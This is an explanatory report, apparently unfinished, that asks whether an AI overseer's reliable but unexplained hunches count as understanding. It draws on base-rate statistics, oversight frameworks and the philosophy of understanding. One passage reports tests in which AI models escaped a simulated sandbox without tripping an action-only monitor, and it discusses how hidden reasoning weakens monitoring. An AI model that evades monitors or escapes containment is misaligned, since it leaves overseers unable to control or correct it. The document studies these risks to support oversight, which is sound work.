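# Whether calibrated intuition counts as understanding for purposes of oversight

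## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people, called overseers, watch what an AI system does and have the power to stop it, reject its output or pass the matter to someone else. People usually assume that an overseer can follow the work, at least well enough to point out a mistake. That assumption is in doubt when AI systems work on problems beyond human ability. An overseer might still reliably sense that a piece of the system's reasoning has gone wrong without being able to say why. This raises a question in the theory of knowledge, whether that person understands the reasoning, and a practical one, whether anybody should put that person in charge of a powerful system, and the two may have different answers.

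### A hunch in 1983, and a purer case

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the best-known person to overrule a machine on a hunch. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning system for nuclear attack, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The system reported an American missile launch. Less than five minutes into the alert, Petrov judged the report false, "largely on a guess" in the words of Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut" to the Washington Post.

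He also had reasons he could state. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, which draws on an interview with him, reports that radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, and that the alert struck him as suspiciously strong and clear. He also knew that the system had flaws. Soviet protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts and treated the radar operators as a support service, so he was discounting the evidence that the rules ranked highest, but he was still weighing evidence. Nobody can now say how much of the decision came from the feeling and how much from the reasons, and Petrov may not have been able to say either. It was also a single call, which a coin flip would have had an even chance of getting right.

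The fault was discovered afterwards. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such readings had failed. Petrov did not know this on the night. He managed detection, which is telling that something is wrong, but others had to do the diagnosis, which is telling what is wrong and where.

In a hypothetical case, an overseer reads an AI system's reasoning on problems that no human can solve, and sometimes raises an alarm. The alarm signals that something is wrong but gives no reason or location. Someone has scored these alarms over several thousand problems against what happened later, such as a proof checker rejecting the proof or a bridge design failing its load test. The overseer flags most of the faulty reasoning and little of the sound reasoning, but can never say what is wrong with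 a flagged piece.

This case matters now because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning that anyone could check, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the British government's AI Security Institute. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only 6-minute problems.

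### What a good record consists of

An overseer's record has two properties that people often confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is a match between confidence and frequency, so that of all the answers an overseer calls 70% likely to be wrong, about 70% are wrong. Discrimination is the ability to separate bad cases from good ones. If 10% of a system's answers are wrong and an overseer calls every answer 10% likely to be wrong, the overseer is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in finding the wrong answers. Poor calibration is a much less serious failing when discrimination is good. An overseer who says "52%" of every wrong answer and "48%" of every right one is badly calibrated, but anyone who tracks the results can learn to read 52% as "wrong". No such correction can make up for a lack of discrimination. In this report, a calibrated intuition is a felt judgment, made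 without stated reasons, that has both properties.

Two numbers describe the discrimination of an overseer who either raises an alarm or stays silent. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. An overseer with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 16, meaning an alarm is 16 times as likely in a bad case as in a good one. That would count as strong evidence in most fields.

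The chance that a particular alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the overseer flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 right ones, then 80 of the 125 alarms are correct, or 64%. If the same overseer checks a better system that errs once in a thousand answers, then out of 100,000 answers the overseer would flag 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 right ones, and about 1.6% of the alarms would be correct.

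| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. After the alarm, the odds that an answer is wrong equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 16, odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, and odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999.

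The overseer is no worse in the last row than in the first. Yet someone who had learned on the first system to feel about 64% sure when an alarm came would be overconfident by a factor of forty if they felt equally sure on the last. Calibration depends on both the overseer and the particular stream of cases. To make alarms as trustworthy on the last system as on the first, with the same sensitivity, the overseer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.045%, which means wrongly flagging roughly one sound answer in 2,200.

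Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly any warning of one is likely to be false. In a made-up example, if the chance of an attack on a given night were one in 100,000 and the system raised a false alarm one night in a thousand, a warning would be right about 1% of the time, even if the system never missed a real attack. The odds of an attack may have been higher than usual on the night of Petrov's alert, because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. But a duty officer in his position who ignored every warning would still have built up an excellent record until a real attack came. When disasters are this rare, it is very hard to tell a gifted overseer from a complacent one by counting successes.

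Whether an alarm that is right 1.6% of the time is useful depends on what people do with it. If it triggers a quick second attempt at the problem, it may be well worth having, since it concentrates errors sixteenfold. If it halts a drug trial, it probably isn't. The alarm is also harder to use because it comes without a reason. A colleague can often dismiss a mistaken objection quickly when it includes a reason, because the reason can be checked. Given 5,075 alarms without reasons, on problems that no human can solve, the colleague has no starting point for finding the 80 that mark real errors.

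### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others with reliable intuition. The two psychologists set out to write about their disagreement but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), adopts Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory. This requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. Fires and chess positions meet the first condition, but Kahneman and Klein argue that long-range political forecasting does not, so no amount of experience helps there.

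Neither condition requires the expert to name the cues. A child can tell dogs from cats without being able to say how. Kahneman and Klein do hold that somebody must in principle be able to specify the valid cues. They mention nurses who could spot infections in newborns before blood tests did but could not at first explain how. Patient interviewers then drew a list of signs from them. So in ordinary cases, "cannot say why" may just mean that nobody has asked in the right way yet. The pure case stipulates that no way of asking will ever work. This assumes more than it seems to, because the cues must be plain enough in the machine's reasoning for a person to pick up, yet no interviewer could ever get that person to name them.

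Statistical modelling is another way to look for the cues. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinicians made from personality-test profiles. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time and people do not. Modelling the overseer's alarms in the same way might partly explain them or produce a cheaper replacement for the overseer. This would be harder for a long machine-written argument, which has no ready-made list of variables like the eleven test scales Goldberg had for each patient.

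The feedback condition is harder to meet. To learn which reasoning is faulty, the overseer needs to find out the right answer, and on superhuman problems that is possible only where an outside check exists, such as a proof checker or an experiment. If the check is quick and easy, there is little need for the overseer's hunches. A useful overseer therefore has to learn on checkable problems and work on uncheckable ones, which succeeds only if the skill carries over. Kahneman and Klein give some reason to worry that it may not. They regard "fractionated expertise" as the rule, meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of a job and poor at others that look much like them. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may do much less well with signs of fraud.

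Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" when it produces wrong intuitions. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. An overseer's alarms could also seem right when they are not. If the organisation discards every answer that raises an alarm, nobody learns which of those answers were sound, and the false alarm rate stays unknown.

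The systems being overseen are also changing quickly. In one of AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while an automated monitor read only their actions and not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against under 15% for models tested earlier. The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor was a program, not a person using intuition, but the result illustrates how a monitor's sensitivity can fall because the system it watches has changed. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening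 faster than they had anticipated. Losing visible reasoning could be a particular problem for human overseers, since many of the cues their intuition would use are presumably in the written reasoning.

The overseer cannot settle any of this by introspection. Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that separates skilled intuitions from mistaken ones, and they report that confidence often depends more on the internal consistency of the evidence than on its quality. Machine-written arguments tend to be consistent and fluent even when they are wrong, so an overseer's feeling that all is well deserves particular suspicion. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, both of which other people can inspect. Trust in an overseer who cannot explain their judgments would therefore have to rest on a file of scored cases, which the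 overseer may never have read.

### What people want from an overseer

Even an excellent track record does not settle which purposes of oversight an overseer can serve. People want at least three things from oversight, and an overseer might deliver one without the others. Meaningful oversight is supervision that lowers the risk of harm. Accountability is an arrangement in which someone must explain conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Correctability is how far people can use the information the overseer supplies to repair errors in a system, rather than only stop it.

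Petrov did well on the first. On the second, RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely, praised him, and later reprimanded him over paperwork. He could at least point out to them that radar had detected nothing, whereas an overseer in the pure case would have only the scored record to show. On the third, he contributed almost nothing beyond the word "false".

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make the fullest attempt to say when oversight is meaningful. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power (the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation in which the overseer has to decide), self-control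 (the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through) and fitting intentions (here, wanting to reduce the risk). They add that the first three conditions together are enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They allow that one could build a different account around another purpose, such as accountability, which is some reason to keep the three wants apart.

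The inarticulate overseer most obviously falls short on epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say this condition requires a sufficient understanding of what the system is doing, what state it is in, what the risks are and what would result from intervening. The overseer in the pure case has very little of this. But they also say that a person who is ignorant of some aspects still has enough access if they know enough to achieve their objectives. Knowing that an answer is probably bad and that they can reject it may be enough if the objective is to keep bad answers from being used, but not if it is to get the system fixed. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, they suggest it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and forward possible issues to the provider. An overseer without reasons can disregard the output, but it is hard to see what issues they could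 describe to the provider.

Causal power is also at risk. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Managers under pressure to ship may well start to disregard alarms that come without an explanation, particularly if more than 98 in 100 are false, as in the last row of the table. The overseer would then lose causal power for lack of reasons, even though the button still worked. Self-control seems unaffected, apart from the ordinary danger of boredom. Intentions are harder for anyone else to check when a verdict comes without reasons, because a lazy or hostile overseer can also say "it feels wrong" and could be detected only from their scores.

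Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a working definition that is kinder to intuition. Human oversight, on their account, is a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce sufficiently the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, often as part of a larger organisation and sometimes with technical help, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The measure of its effectiveness is how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. "Professional judgment" leaves a door open for the hunch, and the measure of success makes no mention of reasons. (The law may be less relaxed, and the EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight of its own.)

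The framework that Gaube and colleagues describe also includes kinds of oversight for which an alarm without an explanation is less useful. Such an alarm is enough for real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output. Systemic oversight means recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system so that the harm does not recur. A single unexplained alarm gives engineers little to work with here, although a few thousand might cluster around one type of problem and so provide a clue. The most demanding standard in the framework is synergy, where the overseer intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately. The false alarm rate matters as much as sensitivity for meeting that standard.

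AISI makes a related distinction, probably unintentionally, in its *Technical primer* (2026), which defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. In most jobs, a supervisor can tell that something is wrong by seeing what the worker is doing. The overseer in the pure case can tell whether the system is functioning as intended without being able to tell what it is doing. Gaube and colleagues write that intervening depends on having "the understanding to recognize when action is needed". The inarticulate overseer has this understanding by stipulation if it amounts only to recognising when to act, but lacks it, however good their scores, if the recognition has to come from a grasp of what has gone wrong.

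## Philosophical accounts of understanding, applied to the overseer who cannot explain

Most philosophers who write about understanding think it requires grasping how things depend on one another. They disagree about what grasping involves and whether it requires being able to explain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), modern philosophers mostly studied knowledge of single facts, such as that it is raining. Interest in understanding revived towards the end of the twentieth century, when Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig each argued that epistemologists were neglecting something people value at least as much as knowledge.

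An example associated with Duncan Pritchard shows the difference between knowing why something is so and understanding why. Faulty wiring burns down a house, and the owner tells their small child so. The child now knows why the house burned down, because the claim is true and comes from someone reliable. But the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and could not say what would have prevented it or whether the toaster might be dangerous too. Many philosophers conclude that the child lacks understanding-why. Paulina Sliwa grants the child some understanding, but thinks the parent understands the fire better because the parent knows more about why it happened.

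Unlike the child, the overseer in the pure case cannot name a cause. The overseer knows at most that something is wrong, and even that is disputed, since not everyone accepts that a reliable feeling is enough for knowledge. But the overseer has an advantage over the child, who has borrowed a belief from somebody else. The overseer responds to the reasoning directly and would usually have stayed silent if it had been sound. The accounts of understanding differ over how much weight to give this responsiveness.

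### Three things an overseer might understand

A parent who never learned algebra may know very well that their son makes mistakes when he rushes his homework before football. The parent understands something about the son and nothing about the algebra. An overseer could be in a similar position, so it helps to separate three things they might understand:

- the AI's reasoning, meaning how the steps of an argument support its conclusion or why they fail to;
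- the AI's tendency to err, meaning what makes the system more or less likely to go wrong;
- the worth of their own alarm, meaning how far anyone should trust it and what would make it less trustworthy.

The AI's reasoning is the hardest of these to understand, and it is usually what people mean when they ask whether an overseer understands.

### Connections, transparency and control

In a 2003 book, Kvanvig held that to understand a subject is to have true beliefs about it and grasp the explanatory connections between them, regardless of how the person came by those beliefs. His example is a reader who happens to pick up an accurate history of the Comanche people's dominance of the southern plains, when most other books on the subject are full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that this lucky reader has knowledge, but Kvanvig says the reader still understands, because they have seen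 how the facts fit together. The overseer, by contrast, has the reliable link to the truth that Kvanvig thinks knowledge requires, but has not seen how the facts fit together.

In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm (2006) objects that luck matters more than Kvanvig allows. Suppose everything in the Comanche book had been invented and happened to be true. A reader might connect the inventions into a very good explanation, but Grimm denies that the reader would understand why the actual Comanches dominated the plains. Kvanvig later considered adding a reliability requirement. If understanding needs both a reliable connection to the world and a grasp of how things fit together, the overseer's record partly meets the first requirement but does not help meet the second.

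Zagzebski holds that understanding is transparent to the person who has it, so that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this idea to the ability to articulate reasons. It uses the example of chicken sexers, who sort chicks by sex and, in the philosophers' version of the job, cannot say how they do it. It seems fair to say that a chicken sexer knows a chick is male, but it sounds wrong to say that somebody understands the American Civil War and cannot explain any of it. The overseer who cannot explain a judgment looks much more like the chicken sexer than like someone who understands the war.

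Full transparency is a very high standard, though, and Grimm argues that nobody's understanding of the natural world meets it. Someone who finds a fridge warm and unplugged may think they understand why it stopped. But perhaps the fridge short-circuited, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. The mistaken explanation would feel just as clear as a correct one. An articulate expert who reviews an AI's proof runs the same risk. Zagzebski's idea still supports a weaker requirement, that a person who understands something can give some answer to the question "why?". The overseer in the pure case also fails this requirement.

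Alison Hills describes in more detail what a person who understands should be able to do. She calls the general idea cognitive control. Someone might accept on trust that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, with only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand, they must be able to work with that relation and draw inferences from it. Hills lists six abilities, which Sullivan examines one by one in *Understanding* (2018). In the list, p is the fact to be understood, q is the reason for it, and p′ and q′ are a similar fact and a similar reason. For the overseer, p might be "this proof fails" and q "step 14 divides by zero".

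| Ability on Hills's list | The overseer in the pure case |
|---|---|
| Follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives | Perhaps, for a simple slip like dividing by zero |
| Explain why p in one's own words | No |
| Draw the conclusion that p, or probably p, from the information that q | Perhaps, if the flaw itself sets off the alarm |
| Draw the conclusion that p′, or probably p′, from the information that q′ | Perhaps, if similar flaws also set it off |
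| Given the information that p, give the right explanation, q | No |
| Given the information that p′, give the right explanation, q′ | No |

Hills treats all six abilities as part of understanding-why, so on her account the overseer does not have it. The two abilities to draw conclusions are harder to judge than they look. Hills says that a person can draw a conclusion from a piece of information without representing that information as their basis, and perhaps without being explicitly aware of it. The overseer might therefore count as drawing a conclusion from a flaw they register without noticing. But she also says that the person must correctly believe q, and it is a stretch to say that someone believes step 14 divides by zero if they would look blank when asked about it.

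Another of Hills's examples bears on whether an overseer can stick to a judgment when someone they trust disagrees. A student reads that Napoleon was well organised, tactically astute and ruthless, and concludes that he was a great general. A trusted teacher says he wasn't, only because the teacher dislikes Napoleon, and the student ignores this. Hills thinks the student no longer knows why Napoleon was a great general, because the teacher's word counts as evidence against it, but still understands why. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, does not share this intuition and suggests the student may only think they understand. Either way, the student has an argument to fall back on, and Petrov had the radar reports. If a trusted engineer assures the overseer that a flagged proof is fine, the overseer has only a feeling to set against that assurance, plus the scored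 record if they have seen it.

### Seeing what depends on what

On Grimm's own account, grasping is an ability to anticipate. Suppose someone in a coffee shop knocks a table with their knee and a cup spills. To understand why it spilled, an onlooker has to pick out the knock from everything else going on, such as the music and the time of day, and see that the cup would not have spilled without the knock. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, compares this to holding a "mobile" map in one's head, on which changing one item shows which others would change.

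Understanding takes more than accepting that one thing depends on another. In an example from the earlier paper, a mechanic tells Grimm that the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen are dead because of a bad ignition switch. Grimm has good reason to believe this, but no idea how a switch could have that effect. A student can likewise accept every line of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see how the theorem depends on those lines. An articulate overseer who asks an AI system what was wrong with its proof, and then repeats the answer, may also sound as if they understand while having no more grasp than the overseer who just says "wrong".

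Elgin and Henk de Regt also connect understanding with ability, especially the ability to handle new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one they have never seen before. De Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. This leaves plenty of room for intuition, since they had in mind abilities like a physicist's feel for how a gas will behave. But the physicist can predict something specific about the gas, such as a rise in pressure, while the overseer can only say "wrong". On this approach, it matters how well the overseer's skill transfers to new cases. If the alarms stay accurate when the system moves from number theory to bridge design, or when the company installs a new model, the overseer has something more like the mechanic's understanding than if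 the alarms are accurate for only one kind of problem.

Elgin is unusual in holding that understanding can rest on claims that are strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives her example of a second grader who thinks that humans descended from apes. Humans and the other great apes actually share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape, but Elgin thinks the child has some grasp of evolution. An overseer might likewise think of an AI system as "getting flustered" by proofs that split into many cases. That is probably a false description of a computer program, but if it helps the overseer predict where the AI will make mistakes, Elgin could count it as some understanding of the AI's tendency to err.

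Pritchard offers a way to resist this conclusion. Scientists who use a simplification, such as the ideal gas law, usually know that it is one, so they need not hold a false belief. A scientist who took the law as literal fact would seem to understand gases less well. The same goes for the overseer. One who really believed that the system had nerves would eventually expect something that doesn't happen, such as better proofs after a rest.

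De Regt also distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. The philosopher Carl Hempel had been wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people often believe they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals propel a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. De Regt's answer is that the feeling is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. An overseer who feels that they have followed the AI's argument may therefore have followed none of it, and one who sincerely says "I have no idea why" may understand more than they think.

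### Understanding without words

Grimm argues that understanding can be inarticulate, drawing on studies of infants and animals. Susan Carey and her colleagues showed infants of 7 to 10 months a bean bag flying out from behind a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants looked noticeably longer if nobody was there than if somebody was. They had apparently inferred that somebody must have thrown the bag. In Alison Gopnik's laboratory, children of two or three worked out which blocks would make a machine play music. New Caledonian crows became warier when a stick moved with no human present to move it.

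Like an alarm, the infant's long look signals that something is off without giving a reason. It is good evidence of understanding because it depends on the right thing, which is whether anyone was there to throw the bean bag. The bag flies out the same way each time.

One objection is that real understanding requires knowing the mechanism. Bradford Skow thinks that someone who knows that acid turned a strip of litmus paper red may still not understand why the colour changed. Grimm finds this too demanding. A cook whose eyes water while chopping carrots and onions can understand that the onions are the cause without knowing any chemistry. Grimm seems right about everyday understanding, but this doesn't help the overseer much. The cook can pick out the onions and Gopnik's toddlers could pick out the right block, but the overseer in the pure case cannot point to the faulty step.

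Grimm accepts that one could reserve a term such as "reflective understanding" for people who can state their reasons. But he suggests that this ability belongs more naturally to wisdom, because people go to a wise person for advice and an inarticulate adviser seems almost a contradiction. Overseers are partly advisers, so when colleagues find an inarticulate overseer lacking, they may be noticing an inability to advise, whether or not the overseer understands.

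Peter Lipton went further, arguing that people can gain understanding without an explanation. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, which are knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility and of how different things fit one pattern, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways. A moving model of the solar system can show somebody why Mars sometimes seems to travel backwards, even if they could not put it into words. Galileo's argument about falling bodies gives knowledge of necessity. If heavy bodies fell faster than light ones, tying a light body to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should also fall faster because it is heavier than either body alone. The contradiction shows that weight cannot affect how fast a body falls, but it does not explain what gravity does.

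Of Lipton's four benefits, the overseer has the best chance of gaining knowledge of how things fit one pattern. After thousands of scored proofs, a person might sense that two proofs are wrong in the same way. Anyone could check this by asking the overseer to group flagged proofs that feel alike and comparing the groups with the kinds of error that later checks find. If they matched, Lipton would have reason to say that the overseer understood something about the errors. Kareem Khalifa replies that each of Lipton's examples has a correct explanation that would provide greater understanding. Explanation therefore remains the standard for judging other routes to understanding, and an overseer who could sort the proofs but not explain them would have only modest understanding.

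A long record of correct alarms cannot by itself show that an overseer grasps anything. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) says that skill need not be more effective than mere knack. It differs because a grasp of the activity guides the skilled person, which an observer may be unable to see from the performance. Bengson also draws on a more observable sign from John Campbell, who holds that someone who understands a tool can use it in many contexts and adjusts systematically when the tool or the target changes. Changing the reasoning under review and watching how the overseer's alarms respond is therefore a more useful test of grasp than counting more successes.

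### Changing one step

In the simplest version of such a test, the tester changes one step in an argument that the overseer has passed as sound, then shows them the altered argument. Some changes should break the argument and others should leave it sound, and both kinds should be equally easy to notice.

The argument "n is divisible by 6, so n is divisible by 3, so n² is divisible by 9" is sound. It stays sound if the 6 is changed to 15, but fails if the 6 is changed to 4, because a number can be divisible by 4 without being divisible by 3. Both edits change one number, so an overseer who reacts to anything unfamiliar would treat them alike. The argument "n is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 2, so n² is divisible by 4" is also sound, even though all three divisors differ from the original. An overseer whose intuition follows the logic should be alarmed by the broken version but not by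 this one.

On superhuman problems, a proof checker could identify the damaging edits, which nobody could do by eye. Suppose an overseer flags 80 of 100 damaging edits and 5 of 100 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 16, which is strong evidence that the overseer's alarm depends on whether the steps support one another. If they instead flag 40 of each, they are reacting to the editing itself. An excellent record on the AI's natural mistakes would then have to come from something else, perhaps a change in tone or length that often accompanies those mistakes. Such a record could collapse as soon as the developers changed the system's writing style.

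The test should also run in reverse. The overseer's alarm should stop if someone repairs the faulty step in a flagged argument, but continue if they only polish some other step.

An overseer who passes might still be spotting bad steps one at a time, as a proofreader spots misspellings, with no sense of how the conclusion depends on them. Grimm borrows from Brian Skyrms the idea of "wiggling" one variable and anticipating which others will wiggle, and from James Woodward the idea that people show understanding by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A harder version of the test would therefore ask the overseer, before they see any edited argument, whether the original would still hold if the 6 were a 4. They could answer yes or no, so they would not need to be articulate.

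An overseer who could answer many such questions correctly would have much of what Grimm means by a grasp. They would also hardly fit the pure case any more, because a questioner could ask them about each step of the argument and use their answers to narrow down where the fault lay.

### The reductionist reply

Reductionists hold that understanding-why is a kind of knowledge, and some argue that it requires no abilities beyond those that ordinary knowledge involves. Sullivan, who defends this claim about abilities, points out that a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been different. The driver would pass a version of the altered-step test, because their belief changes with the light, but that doesn't mean they understand why the light is red. This is a good reason not to treat a pass on the simple version of the test as proof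 of understanding.

Sullivan also describes a detective whose judgment, fine-tuned over time, lets them tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones as if by second nature. In Sullivan's view, this "feel" for sources gives the detective ordinary knowledge of facts. The overseer is much like this detective, and by the same reasoning could know from a feel for proofs that a proof is faulty, but not why.

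Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". He holds that understanding why something is so amounts to knowing a correct explanation of it, and that the only abilities it requires are the reliable ones used in knowing that explanation. The overseer knows no explanation of why the proof fails, so they do not understand why it fails, whatever the pattern of their alarms. Khalifa requires less special ability than Hills or Grimm do, but his account is less favorable to the overseer than Grimm's.

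One possible answer to Sullivan is that people use abilities to know things but gain abilities by understanding them. The driver needs working eyes to know that the light is red, but gains no new skill by knowing it. Someone who comes to understand why a proof fails may be able to repair it or recognise the same flaw elsewhere. This answer may preserve the idea that understanding is special, but it doesn't show that the overseer understands, because after raising the alarm about a proof, the overseer can only reject it.

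### How the answer changes with the object

The accounts leave more room for an overseer to understand the AI's tendency to err. Suppose an overseer can reliably predict which of two problems the system is more likely to get wrong, and how the odds would change if a problem were longer or split into more cases. That overseer would grasp dependence in Grimm's sense, even if they could not follow a single proof. If they could also correctly explain that the system errs because it loses track of cases, Hills and Khalifa would have much less reason to object.

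The table's verdict for each account is an inference, since the philosophers were not writing about AI overseers. The reasoning column concerns the overseer in the pure case unless it states a condition, and the alarm column assumes an overseer who has studied the file of scored cases.

| Account | The AI's reasoning | The AI's tendency to err | The worth of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | No | If they see what connects the failures | Yes |
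| Zagzebski | No | If they can give reasons | Yes |
| Hills | No | If they can explain the pattern | Yes |
| Grimm | If they can anticipate the effect of changing a step | If they can anticipate what raises or lowers the risk | Yes |
| Elgin and de Regt | Perhaps a little, if the skill extends to new cases | Yes, if their picture of the system works on new cases | Yes |
| Lipton | Perhaps a little, if they can sort flaws by kind | Perhaps, if they see a pattern without being able to state it | Yes |
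| Sullivan and Khalifa | No | If they know a correct explanation of the errors | Yes |

The worth of the alarm is the easy case because it is a matter of statistics, which people can learn and explain. An overseer who has read the file can answer what-if questions exactly, such as how much less often an alarm would be right if the system made fewer mistakes. They can teach this to a colleague and apply it to a different system. But they would not understand why the alarm works unless they also knew which cues set it off.

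A manager could read the same file and understand how far to trust the alarm just as well, even if the overseer had never seen the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle, which represents the object to us. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel, and the gauge is only the vehicle. To the manager, the inarticulate overseer is a kind of gauge. A gauge can be very useful without understanding petrol, if somebody knows when to trust it. But then the manager understands the instrument, and on problems beyond human ability there may be nobody who understands the reasoning.

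## Whether knowing how to spot bad reasoning is knowledge of facts

The overseer in the pure case can tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning, which in everyday speech counts as knowing how to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. If it does, the overseer already knows some fact about how to spot bad reasoning, and a patient interviewer might hope to help them put it into words. Otherwise, there may be no such fact for the overseer to state, just as there may be none behind a cyclist's ability to balance.

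### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction between knowing-how and knowing-that famous in a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). Knowing-that is knowing a fact, for example that the Romans had a camp in a certain place. Knowing-how is being able to do something intelligently, such as cook, fish or argue. Ryle argued against intellectualism, the view that knowing-how consists in, or depends on, knowing facts. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

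Reasoning was one of Ryle's main examples of knowing how. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he points out that people avoided and detected fallacies before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic. Likewise, a witty person can tell a good joke from a bad one without being able to give a recipe for either. In his 1945 lecture, Ryle mentions in passing a pure case of intuition, a man who has a correct "hunch" that his own arguments are invalid but can find no fallacy in them. Ryle does not say what the hunch consists in.

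His main argument against intellectualism is a regress. Suppose that a journal has asked a mathematician, the referee, to check a proof, and that nobody can do anything intelligently without first consulting a rule.

1. To check line 14 intelligently, the referee must first consider a suitable rule, such as "make sure nobody has divided by zero".
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. She might call to mind a rule about triangles, or a recipe for soup.
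3. She therefore has to consider the rule intelligently, which means first consulting another rule about which rules to consider.
4. Consulting that rule intelligently requires yet another, and so on without end.

The referee could never begin checking the proof. Since people do check proofs intelligently, the supposition must be false. Ryle compares the supposition to a world where nobody has any money, so nobody can get a loan.

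Even if the referee had the right rule, she would still have to apply it. Ryle adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. More premises of this kind would not help, because the pupil has enough information but does not know how to draw a conclusion from it. A referee spends most of her time judging inferences like this one.

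### Can an intellectualist escape the regress?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, whose *Knowing How* (2001) revived intellectualism, reply that people do some things, such as digesting food, without knowing how to do them. If considering a rule can be as unintentional as digestion, it doesn't require knowing how, and the regress stops. In *Against intellectualism* (2005), Noë objects that digestion is a process inside a person, not something the person does. Considering a rule might be unconscious and still be something the person does.

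Another reply is that people can use a fact without consulting it. In Carl Ginet's example, someone leaving a room shows that they know that turning the knob opens the door, but they need not formulate the thought. Stanley makes the same reply in *Know How* (2011). He accepts that the regress defeats the view that people must consult rules before they act, but he considers that view absurd. He says a reasonable intellectualist holds only that knowledge of facts guides what people do.

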